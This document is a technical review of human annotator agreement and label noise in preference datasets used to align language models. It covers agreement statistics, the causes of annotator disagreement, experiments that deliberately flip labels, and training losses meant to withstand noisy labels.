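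For graded scales, researchers often use a quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two scores. On a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), scores of −3 and 3 receive nine times the penalty of scores of −1 and 1. But scores of −1 and 1 receive the same penalty as scores of −3 and −1, even though the annotators disagree about which answer is better only in the first case. Standard Bradley-Terry training uses only which answer is preferred, so weighted kappa partly measures differences in strength of preference that the training ignores.

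Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between labels on the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. For the table above, alpha is 0.06. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with items that only some of them saw. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend it for such incomplete designs and advise against relying on percentages. *HelpSteer2* (2024) instead uses weighted Cohen's kappa, on the grounds that its roughly 1,000 annotators rarely shared many items.

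### Agreement in published datasets

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a researcher and a hired annotator picked the same best summary only 38% of the time, but they were choosing among several, so chance agreement was well below half. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators comparing pairs of summaries matched the researchers' choices about 73% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, 80% of the easiest, and 95% of those they had discussed. Agreement therefore depends at least as much on how far apart the two answers are as on who is judging, so it is risky to rank datasets by their agreement rates.

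*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that researchers and annotators agreed 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Fifty people whom Wu recruited matched the published labels 56.1% of the time. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 720 of Anthropic's pairs relabelled. Two annotators gave the same verdict 59% of the time when "no preference" counted as a separate verdict, and 81% of the time when it counted as matching any verdict.

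Agreement is much higher in two NVIDIA datasets. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.878, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) reports 0.890 on 40,476 pairs. The table compares these results with the others. Results from before 2025 are historical, because the answers that annotators judged came from models far weaker than today's.

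| Dataset | Task and scale | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 summaries (history) | Pick the best of several | Annotator picks one | 38% with researchers |
| 2020 summaries (history) | Choose between two | Excluded | 73% with researchers |
| HH-RLHF, 2022 (history) | Choose between two | Published label always names a winner | 63% with researchers |
| HelpSteer2, 2024 (history) | Rate each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 | Equal ratings allowed | Weighted kappa 0.465 at first, 0.706 after filtering and review |
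| MultiPref, 2024 (history) | Choose between two, slightly or significantly | Allowed | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 (history) | Choose between two, in six grades | Not allowed; averages near zero dropped | Weighted kappa 0.489 at first, 0.878 after filtering |
| Anthropic pairs relabelled, 2025 | Choose between two, with strength | Allowed | 59%, or 81% if a tie matches anything; kappa 0.40 |
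| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Choose between two, in six grades | Not allowed; averages near zero kept in this figure | Weighted kappa 0.890 after filtering |

Even the 2025 rows are based on older answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev used pairs from 2022, and the HelpSteer3 answers came from 17 models popular in August 2024. *TaP* (2025) reports human agreement near 80% on 300 sampled prompts, above the more usual 60 to 75%.

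Filtering considerably raised the highest agreement figures in the table. For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators judged each pair. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three scores closest to each other and dropped the 10% of pairs where those three still spanned more than two points. Together, these steps raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. They then dropped the 22% whose average score rounded to zero, including pairs scored −1, −1 and 1, for which a majority vote would have produced a winner.

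Even random labels would have an excellent kappa after these filters. If three annotators each chose among the six scores by rolling a die, 60 of the 216 possible combinations would span two points or less. In six of those, the annotators favour different answers and the average rounds to zero, so the last filter removes them. In the remaining 54, all three annotators favour the same answer, and the weighted kappa across these combinations is between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on whether the step from −1 to 1 counts as one point or two. However, only a quarter of the random labels survive the filters, compared with roughly 70% of the real ones. The unfiltered kappa and the share of pairs dropped are therefore more informative about the annotators than the final kappa.

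In theory, the choice of which annotators to hire should also matter most for the dropped pairs. Without them, the reward model has to score answers to divisive questions by generalising from pairs on which people agreed.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and in a version of HelpSteer2 that kept every annotation. They call a pair diverging if annotators disagree about which answer is better, excluding pairs where everyone chose a tie or only a slight preference. Diverging pairs make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

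The researchers studied 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to well over 100%.

| Cause | What divides annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
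| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which poem or story is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether caution is called for | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
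| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a mistake matters, or whether anyone noticed it | 14% | 24% |

Most of this disagreement is about style. In one MultiPref pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Safety and the choice between refusals rarely come up in HelpSteer2 but are common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. An overall agreement rate therefore gives little idea of how often annotators disagree over values, which depends on the mix of prompts.

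The researchers inferred the causes behind these categories by reading the answers, without asking the annotators, and agreed only moderately with each other about them, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. More importantly, a sensible reason for preferring the short answer about necklaces doesn't show that the annotator had a settled preference for short answers.

Dsouza and Kovatchev tested whether annotators disagree because of the answer pairs themselves or because of how the question is asked. They recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computing course and used an even mix of helpfulness and harmlessness items. Each annotator judged the same items in two formats at different times, once rating each answer alone from 1 to 5 and once choosing between the two answers. Two annotators judged each item, and the researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

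Neither format produced clearly better agreement. Annotators gave the same verdict 59% of the time in the choice format and 54% of the time in the rating format, where the higher-rated answer counts as the winner. If a tie counts as matching any verdict, agreement is 81% for choices and 86% for ratings. The winner implied by an annotator's ratings matched that same annotator's direct choice only 60% of the time, which is about as often as two different annotators agreed when using the same format.

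Annotators also disagreed on different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two annotators differed by at least three points, which applied to about 10% of ratings and 13% of comparisons. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25, where identical sets would score 1 and unrelated sets of these sizes a little over 0.1. Which items a developer screens out as ambiguous therefore depends partly on the format. The language models tested as annotators agreed with each other more than people did, but they matched human choices only moderately and human judgments of strength poorly.

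### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how consistently users chose between answers that drew on their stored personal details and answers that did not. The answers came from recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5. After three days, ten participants judged 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for answers they had first called much better and 59% for those they had called slightly better.

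The 68% self-agreement rate gives only a rough idea of label noise, because there were just ten people and a change from a preference to "about the same" counted as a failure. If a person picks their usual favourite with probability $q$ on each occasion, and we ignore ties, the chance that they make the same choice twice is $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Setting this to 0.68 gives $q = 0.8$, so about one label in five would go against the annotator's usual choice.

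Annotators are more consistent with themselves on some other judgments. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, and their ratings were highly stable when they repeated the task after a substantial delay, even with the answers in reverse order. This may be because judging similarity doesn't require a view about what a good answer is.

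An experiment by Wu suggests that people can hold their choices lightly. Wu had 50 online annotators choose the better of two answers and then justify the choice on a page that showed only the chosen answer. On 200 occasions the page showed the rejected answer instead, and annotators failed to report the switch 91% of the time. For a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star, one annotator chose an answer that mentioned the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, the annotator praised it as specific and accurate. A fluent written justification, which several datasets collect, is therefore poor evidence that a label reflects a firm preference. The result doesn't show that 91% of the original labels were arbitrary, since the annotators might have made the same choice again with both answers in view.

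### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues offer the most extensive analysis of self-consistency, using two existing datasets. In PRISM, people from many backgrounds chatted with language models and scored the replies. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 annotators each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, so the dataset contains more disagreement than a set of everyday requests would.

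Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms systematically repeats items, so the researchers used text embeddings to find pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts within annotators. On this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

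Comparing similar rather than identical prompts inflates both figures. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical replies, so in the rest the annotator was scoring two different texts. A robustness check on a much wider pool of PRISM pairs gave an inconsistency rate near 55%, probably because that pool includes many different replies to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

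The 673 PluriHarms observations come from just seven pairs of prompts. In four of the pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. In one of these pairs, the first prompt asks about children tormenting a stray cat, and the second asks for days of abuse with a description of the injuries. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistent ratings differed by more than 15 points in the direction the researchers considered correct.

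The remaining three pairs are a cleaner test because the wording differs but the request is essentially the same. Ratings of the two wordings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for questions about finding flaws in software, and 24% for requests to override a reactor's safety systems. One annotator gave the two reactor requests 100 and 0. The average rating also fell from 80 to 65 between the two wordings, so collecting more ratings of one version wouldn't have removed the effect. In a follow-up survey of 15 people, one of two reworded pairs produced a statistically significant shift.

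PRISM does contain some true repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which an annotator had scored the same reply to the same prompt from the same model at least 15 points apart. The gaps averaged 35 points and reached 90. They sorted the cases by hand into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no opinion to express | 25 (57%) | An accurate reply about burying a geocache: 89, then 15 |
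| Constructed preference: a judgment formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | An offer to change the subject from slavery: 90, then 59 |
| Measurement artifact: confusion or inattention | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the prompt: 91, then 50 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | Agreement that no good person leads an insurrection: 63, then 85 |

These shares cover only the 44 cases the researchers picked because the scores differed, so the table doesn't show how often annotators contradict themselves. The sorting also relied on judgment. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes, but the researchers had used the type of content to decide whether an opinion was plausible. The evidence about values is even weaker, since only four of the 44 cases concerned value-laden content.

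Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent annotators shift the overall ratings. For each annotator in PluriHarms, they divided the variance of ratings within a harm theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variance across random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 counts as consistent. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between the ratio and an annotator's mean rating was −0.65. If the measure is sound, unreliable annotators make the pooled data more permissive as well as noisier.

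That condition is doubtful because prompts within a theme range from mild to extreme by design. An annotator who carefully separates mild prompts from extreme ones will have high variance within the theme and look inconsistent, while one who marks everything about self-harm as dangerous will look consistent. The link between consistency and strictness may partly reflect how much annotators rely on a prompt's topic when they judge it.

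The best-known result, that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, needs similar care. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the harm rating exceeded 50. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure matches the sum of the two, 28 of 150, so it seems to combine two separate comparisons. The researchers also give no figure for removing a random half of the annotators, which would probably also have reversed some verdicts on prompts rated this close to 50.

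Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model, and they say it remains an open question whether filtering or reweighting by consistency would improve a reward model.

### Noise, opinion, or no opinion

People who build datasets mostly treat disagreement as something to remove. Wang, Zeng and colleagues credit their high kappa to demanding recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers and items that divided annotators. They say wide disagreement on a pair suggests that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something important. They drop the pair in both cases, though these are very different problems.

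Kraus and Kroll recommend clear instructions, practice rounds, short sessions and pilot studies, which should remove errors caused by confusion and fatigue. How much disagreement should remain after that depends on the task. Counting the words in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is a mistake. Classifying an image allows some reasonable doubt. Deciding whether a remark is sexist draws on the annotator's own experience and beliefs, so they want to keep that disagreement and analyse it.

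Guidelines can increase agreement among annotators while making their labels less meaningful. In a study of television violence, researchers focused so heavily on agreement that their coding scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Coders applied the scheme consistently, but few viewers would have accepted that classification. Rules for judging harmful answers could likewise produce consistent labels that reflect the rules better than they reflect anyone's values.

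Xu and colleagues go further and argue that preserving legitimate variation is worthwhile in itself, even where it doesn't improve a model's performance. They want developers to choose annotators as carefully as a pollster chooses respondents and to publish every individual label. Where a system must reach one decision, they suggest recording the dissent, as courts do. They rely on Zhang and colleagues' finding that errors account for less than a quarter of disagreements, but acknowledge that telling errors from real variation is difficult in practice.

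Ghafouri and colleagues dispute both camps' assumption that each label reflects a preference. If an annotator has no view about a greeting, better guidelines won't uncover one, and a model of diverse opinions will treat the lack of a view as diversity. The researchers would discard labels given without a view and use methods for plural values only when annotators have values on the matter.

The available figures suggest that much of the disagreement between people would also appear within one person asked twice. In one study, participants repeated their own preference 68% of the time. In another, they matched themselves across formats hardly more often than they matched each other. These results make it hard to accept that three quarters of disagreement reflects stable differences in outlook. Stable traits also explain little in PluriHarms, where demographic and psychological measures alone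 account for 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings. However, Li and colleagues point out that most of the variance is between prompts, which leaves little for traits to explain.

But the same figures don't suggest that better screening would remove most disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistency across the whole pool rather than in a few careless annotators, and they could not predict it from annotators' backgrounds. In the 2020 summarisation work, leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the researchers did not help. To settle the matter for values, a study would need to collect repeated judgments from many people on contested moral questions and measure agreement within and between people on the same items, which none of these studies did.

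### From low agreement to a different model

Low agreement means that the labels could have come out differently. It doesn't follow that the trained model would have.

An average agreement rate doesn't show how disagreement is spread across pairs. Agreement of 73% would arise if every pair divided annotators 84 to 16, or if annotators were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. Suppose a different annotator pool shifted support for one answer by five percentage points on every divided pair. With beta at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the theoretical model would still choose the majority's answer more than 99.99% of the time in the first case. In the second case, its rate of choosing the answer that lost support on an evenly split pair could fall from 50% to 12%.

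Pooling judgments also makes the results more consistent. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers, and the researchers repeatedly split the judgments into random halves. The overall preferences estimated from the two halves were almost the same, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975 depending on whether the advertisements were labeled. Training combines judgments across related pairs in a similar way. However, random halves of one pool share its biases, so agreement between them can't show whether the wrong people were hired.

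A developer can't count on the reward model to identify the divided pairs either. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small score gaps identify pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. Their standard reward models did slightly worse than chance, even when trained on every individual label. Models that predicted a spread of scores for each answer did better. Given one strongly divided pair and one other pair, the best of these models would pick out the divided one about 65% of the time. An LLM judge declared a winner about as often on divided MultiPref pairs (74%) as on agreed ones (73%).

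High agreement among annotators doesn't guarantee a robust model, because developers can raise agreement by hiring people who think alike. Two groups hired this way might each be nearly unanimous about whether a chatbot should explain how to smack a dog, but give opposite answers.

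## Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose

Agreement studies stop before training, so to measure what wrong labels do to a model, researchers reverse some labels on purpose and train on the result. In the cleanest version, they treat one reward model, called the gold model, as the truth. They use it to label pairs of answers, reverse a chosen share of those labels, and train a language model on the corrupted set. They then use the gold model to measure the trained model's win rate against the starting model. Because the gold model's original labels count as correct, the researchers know exactly how many labels are wrong, which nobody knows for human labels.

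### How win rates fall as noise rises

Gao and colleagues carried out the founding study of this kind. They trained T5-Large (770 million parameters) and used T5-XXL (11 billion), which they had first trained on human preference pairs, as the gold model. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in dialogues from Anthropic's dataset. For each prompt, the starting model wrote eight answers, which the researchers paired at random before applying DPO with beta set to 0.5.

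The experiments produced wrong labels in three ways. Random noise flips every label with the same probability. Stochastic noise labels the first answer as better with probability $\sigma((r_1-r_2)/\gamma)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two answers' gold scores. Pairs with similar scores are therefore mislabeled more often than pairs with very different scores, and a higher $\gamma$ produces more errors. Gaussian noise adds a random error to each gold score before the two are compared, which imitates a reward model that has learned people's preferences imperfectly.

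When $\gamma$ is 1, stochastic noise is the Bradley-Terry model. By the researchers' calibration, a little over 20% of labels in the summary task and nearly 30% in the dialogue task would then contradict the gold model. If the gold scores are on the scale that Bradley-Terry assumes, an annotator who behaves exactly as this standard model predicts would count as 20 to 30% noisy.

All three kinds of noise did about the same harm at the same error rate, and the harm grew faster as the rate rose. Adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Models trained with 45% wrong labels still beat the starting model more than half the time. The win rate dropped below one half only at 50% noise, where the labels contain no information.

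Other papers often misquote this result. The abstract says that a ten-point increase in noise can lower win rate by 30 points, without giving the noise level at which this happens. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) repeats the figure as if it applied at any level. It holds only above 40% noise, and Gao and colleagues put the noise in real datasets at 20 to 40%. A developer who cut noise from 25% to 15% should expect to gain less than ten points of win rate.

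The theory of label flips predicts a curve of roughly this shape. If the gold model always ranks the same answer higher and both answers start with equal odds, the ideal model's odds of choosing that answer at flip rate $e$ are $((1-e)/e)^{1/\beta}$. With beta at 0.5, it chooses that answer 99% of the time at 10% noise, 94% at 20%, 84% at 30%, 69% at 40% and 50% at 50%. The successive losses are about 5, 10, 15 and 19 points. Only the shape is comparable, because a choice between two fixed answers isn't the same as a win rate.

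Gao and colleagues also tested simple defences against noise. Raising beta didn't help and sometimes hurt, and increasing dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, clearly made results worse. Discarding pairs on which the gold model was less than 80% confident helped against stochastic and Gaussian noise, even though it removed more than half the data. It didn't help against random noise, which is as common among clear pairs as among close ones. Because the filter used the gold model's own scores, its benefit is a best case that real developers can't count on.

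### Reversing human labels

Later experiments mostly start from public datasets and reverse some of the labels already there. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, did this with the same two kinds of task and had GPT-5 judge the answers. Their win rates for ordinary DPO against the starting model were:

| Model and task | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
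|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

On average, flipping the first 20% of labels lowered win rate by 7 points, and flipping the next 20% lowered it by another 10. These figures may understate the effect of noise because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the original labels already contain errors. If a quarter of them are wrong, flipping a random 20% of all labels corrects some errors while creating others, so the total error rate rises only to $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.2 = 35\%$. Flipping 40% raises it to 45%. The experiment would then cover only 20 points of actual noise, from 25% to 45%, and win rate would fall by about 8.5 points for every ten points of noise.

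A supposedly clean dataset can contain many errors. Wu recounts that UltraFeedback, a set of AI-labelled answers that several of these experiments use, had a scoring bug that people found only by inspecting the data by hand, months after release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples.

*The Paradox of Preference* (Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar, 2024) found almost no effect from reversing labels. The study applied DPO to Zephyr-7B using about 5,200 conversations and measured the result on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. With human labels, the model scored 6.72 on clean data, 6.73 with a quarter of the labels reversed and 6.70 with half reversed. With labels from GPT-4 Turbo, the best score of all came from reversing half of them.

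But the starting model had already scored 6.75, so training on the clean human labels had produced no gain that MT-Bench could detect and that flipping labels could undo. A flat noise curve is evidence of robustness only if the clean labels changed the measured behaviour. The appendix reports a different pattern for UltraFeedback, where clean labels raised the score to 7.23. Reversing 5% of them cut it to 6.87, and reversing 25% cut it to 6.69, below the starting score. The drop at 5% is steep for so few errors, though chance may have contributed because MT-Bench has only 80 questions.

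### Damage that accuracy conceals

Reward models can look unaffected by noise because they are usually tested on accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which they score the preferred answer higher. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four datasets. With 30% of labels reversed, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy.

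These percentages make the models look better than they are, because random guessing is right half the time. If a model trained on clean labels is right on 65% of pairs, guessing would keep 77% of that accuracy. The lowest result, 79% for a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, could therefore mean that the model did little better than guessing.

Shen and colleagues also found that noise pulled the predicted preferences towards 50%, usually without reversing them. Reward models trained on clean labels were overconfident, so the noise improved calibration. Reversing 30% of UltraFeedback's labels reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.18 to 0.09.

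Wu directly measured how flipped labels shrink the average gap between a reward model's scores for winning and losing answers, using HH-RLHF and two models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Flipping 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, but the score gap halved at a flip rate of 16% in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one. In theory, the gap should halve at 19% for a pair on which careful annotators would split 90 to 10.

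A developer can offset a smaller gap with a lower beta if the ranking stays the same. To test the ranking, Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers for each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. The benefit of picking shrank as corruption rose and disappeared at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising with the number of candidates, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. Even at 50% corruption the scores were not random, since their correlation with answer length had grown from 0.16 to 0.39.

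It is unclear whether larger models resist noise better. Wu's larger model did, but it also had a different architecture. In Shen and colleagues' results on the same dataset, the 7-billion-parameter base model lost more of its accuracy than the 350-million one. The largest model in any of these experiments had 13 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about today's leading systems.

### Errors that follow a pattern

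Wu next reversed 30% of labels, choosing pairs by the gap between their scores. Reversing the labels on pairs with the widest gaps left the signal largely intact, but reversing those on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. In the second case, the smaller model changed its verdict on 40% of pairs, almost as many as when Wu reversed half of all labels at random.

This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that stochastic noise did no extra harm, even though it also fell mostly on close pairs. A likely explanation is that stochastic noise never makes the wrong label more probable than the right one. Wu reversed the labels on all of the closest pairs, so training on them consistently pushed the model toward the opposite preference.

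Xu and colleagues reversed labels according to a rule based on features such as answer length, then trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, with DPO. On UltraFeedback, reversing 10% of labels lowered the win rate from 67% to 60%. On HH_Golden, a dataset in which the winning and losing answers differ markedly in style, it lowered the win rate from 87% to 34%, although accuracy fell only from 99% to 94%. They did not compare this with random flips, so the dataset itself may explain part of the drop. Still, adding ten points of noise did more damage here than anywhere on Gao and colleagues' curve, so the error rate alone is not enough to predict the harm.

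### Two corrections that depend on the flip rate

Label smoothing, which its users call conservative DPO or cDPO, assumes that each label has a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong and trains the model partly towards the opposite label. If $u$ is the score gap in favour of the labelled winner, the loss is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(u) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-u)$$

The label-smoothed DPO loss has slope $\sigma(u)-(1-\varepsilon)$. On a pair with a single label, training stops widening the gap between the two responses once the predicted preference $\sigma(u)$ reaches $1-\varepsilon$, whereas ordinary DPO keeps widening it. This limits how much the model can learn from any one mislabeled pair.

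Smoothing does not undo the noise, though. Suppose a share $q$ of the labels on similar pairs favours one answer. Averaging the loss over those labels and setting the slope to zero gives

$$\sigma(u) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon$$

This is the flip formula again. The flips have already pulled the preference towards one half, and smoothing pulls it further.

The unbiased loss of Wang and colleagues works in the other direction. It passes the model's prediction through the flip formula before comparing it with the label:

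$$-\log\left[(1-\eta)\,\sigma(u) + \eta\,\sigma(-u)\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the assumed flip rate. The best fit makes the expression in brackets equal to $q$, so

$$\sigma(u) = \frac{q-\eta}{1-2\eta}$$

In the earlier pet example, where flips cut a 90% preference to 74%, the formula returns $0.54/0.6 = 0.90$. Chowdhury and colleagues' earlier correction, rDPO, aims at the same value but treats individual pairs differently. It keeps widening the score gap even when the model already agrees with the label. With the newer loss, a label that the model strongly contradicts has almost no effect. This protects the model from accidental labeling errors, but it would also weaken labels that correct a confident mistake by the model.

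The table shows the preference each method would fit when the true flip rate is 20%, for one pair with a clear majority and one that splits people 60 to 40.

| Assumed flip rate | Smoothing, true 90% | Unbiased, true 90% | Smoothing, true 60% | Unbiased, true 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary loss) | 74% | 74% | 56% | 56% |
| 10% | 69% | 80% | 55% | 58% |
| 20% (correct) | 64% | 90% | 54% | 60% |
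| 30% | 60% | 100% | 52% | 65% |
| 40% | 55% | 100% | 51% | 80% |

Assuming too low a noise rate leaves some of the noise in place, while assuming too high a rate makes the unbiased loss exaggerate the majority's support. On the divided pair, an assumed rate of 40% turns 60% support into 80%. With beta at 0.5 and equal starting odds, the trained model would then choose the majority's answer 94% of the time instead of 69%.

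Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that overestimating the flip rate is safe. Their proof assumes that every pair has one certainly better answer, so the correct fit is a 100% preference for that answer and overestimating does no harm. The proof doesn't apply to questions that really divide people, where too high an estimate removes the minority's preference from the fit.

The labels alone are not enough to determine the right flip rate to assume. A 74% majority could result from 90% support with a fifth of the labels flipped, or from 74% support with no flips. Telling these apart requires repeated judgments by the same people or some outside standard. Wang and colleagues tune the assumed rate like any other training setting.

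Smoothing has done poorly in experiments, as the algebra suggests. In Devanathan and colleagues' main tests, it scored below ordinary DPO at every flip rate. When they tuned beta at 5% flips, the two were level, at 7.06 and 7.08. In Wang and colleagues' tests, smoothing was slightly worse than DPO for both models, averaged over the settings. Their unbiased loss raised the average win rate from 71% to 86% for the Llama model and from 66% to 79% for the Qwen model.

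Some of that gain probably has little to do with noise. On summaries with no added label flips, the unbiased loss raised the Llama model's win rate from 72% to 86%. IPO, a method that aims for a fixed score gap and makes no assumption about wrong labels, raised it just as much. Both losses limit how hard training pushes on individual pairs, which may explain most of the improvement on summaries.

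### Working out which labels are wrong

Other methods try to avoid assuming a single flip rate. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) proposes Dr. DPO, which weights each pair by how well its label fits the model's current preferences. With 40% of the labels in Anthropic's data flipped at random, it raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 55% to 59% and its win rate from 49% to 62%. Oddly, that win rate was higher than the 57% Dr. DPO achieved with no added flips, so small differences in these results deserve little weight.

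The approach can backfire when label errors lean the same way. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels to favour shorter answers and found that Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO once the flips reached 20%. Presumably the model learned the bias early, which made the biased labels look plausible and the correct ones look like mistakes.

Xu and colleagues use a small logistic regression to estimate the probability that each pair's label is flipped, based on the length of the answers, how improbable they are under the language model and how far apart their scores are. Training alternates between this regression and the language model. When the estimate exceeds one half, training can reverse the label. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels reversed by rule, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 56% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 59%. The test suited the method because it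 used another logistic regression on similar features to choose which labels to reverse. Real annotators may err for reasons unrelated to an answer's length.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how reliable each annotator is. If the model currently gives a label probability $p$, and its annotator is right with probability $\eta_k$, then the chance that the label is correct is

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)}$$

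Training moves the model's prediction towards $w$, and the annotator's new reliability is the average $w$ of their labels. The two steps then repeat. Suppose the model gives a label a probability of 0.2. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, $w$ is 0.69, so the label still raises the model's prediction substantially. If the reliability is 0.6, $w$ is only 0.27, so the label has almost no effect. If the reliability is below 0.5, $w$ is below 0.2, so the label lowers the prediction.

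The method raised DPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark, by up to seven points. The data behind that figure didn't identify annotators, so Cao and colleagues treated all labels as one person's. On MultiPref, which has 227 identified annotators, the gains were 3.0 points for Mistral-7B and 4.4 for Llama-3-8B. The seven-point gain also depended on starting from an assumed reliability of 0.9. With starting values of 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, the gain was only two to three points, so this method too relies on a good guess about the noise.

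### When a dissenting label counts as an error

Cao and colleagues assume that every pair has a single noise-free preference, so reliability means agreement with the model, which reflects the majority of labels. If an annotator sincerely and consistently preferred the list of ways to discipline a pet when most others preferred the refusal, the formula would lower their reliability just as it would a careless annotator's, and each round of training would reduce their influence further. On MultiPref the method found a reliable majority and a tail of annotators with low scores, but the scores can't distinguish careless annotators from those with unusual views.

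*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, by Huang, Zong and colleagues, also estimates annotators' reliability and gives more weight to pairs on which people agree. This weighting suits questions with a right answer, but on contested questions it reduces the influence of the labels that the trained model is, in theory, most sensitive to.

The tests of these methods would not reveal such a loss, because they measure whether answers are better according to a gold model, an LLM judge or held-out labels, and don't track which positions the model takes on disputed questions. Random flips would also be a poor way to study those positions, since they weaken the majority's view without replacing it with another.

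## Experiments that change whose judgments are used

The earliest evidence on how much the choice of annotators matters is from 2022, when InstructGPT's developers checked whether their results held for people who had not labelled the training data.

### Annotators left out of InstructGPT's training

Ouyang and colleagues found that their training annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Through the same companies, they also hired a second group of annotators who didn't take the screening test and produced no training data. These annotators agreed with one another on 77.3% of comparisons, and they preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the training annotators did.

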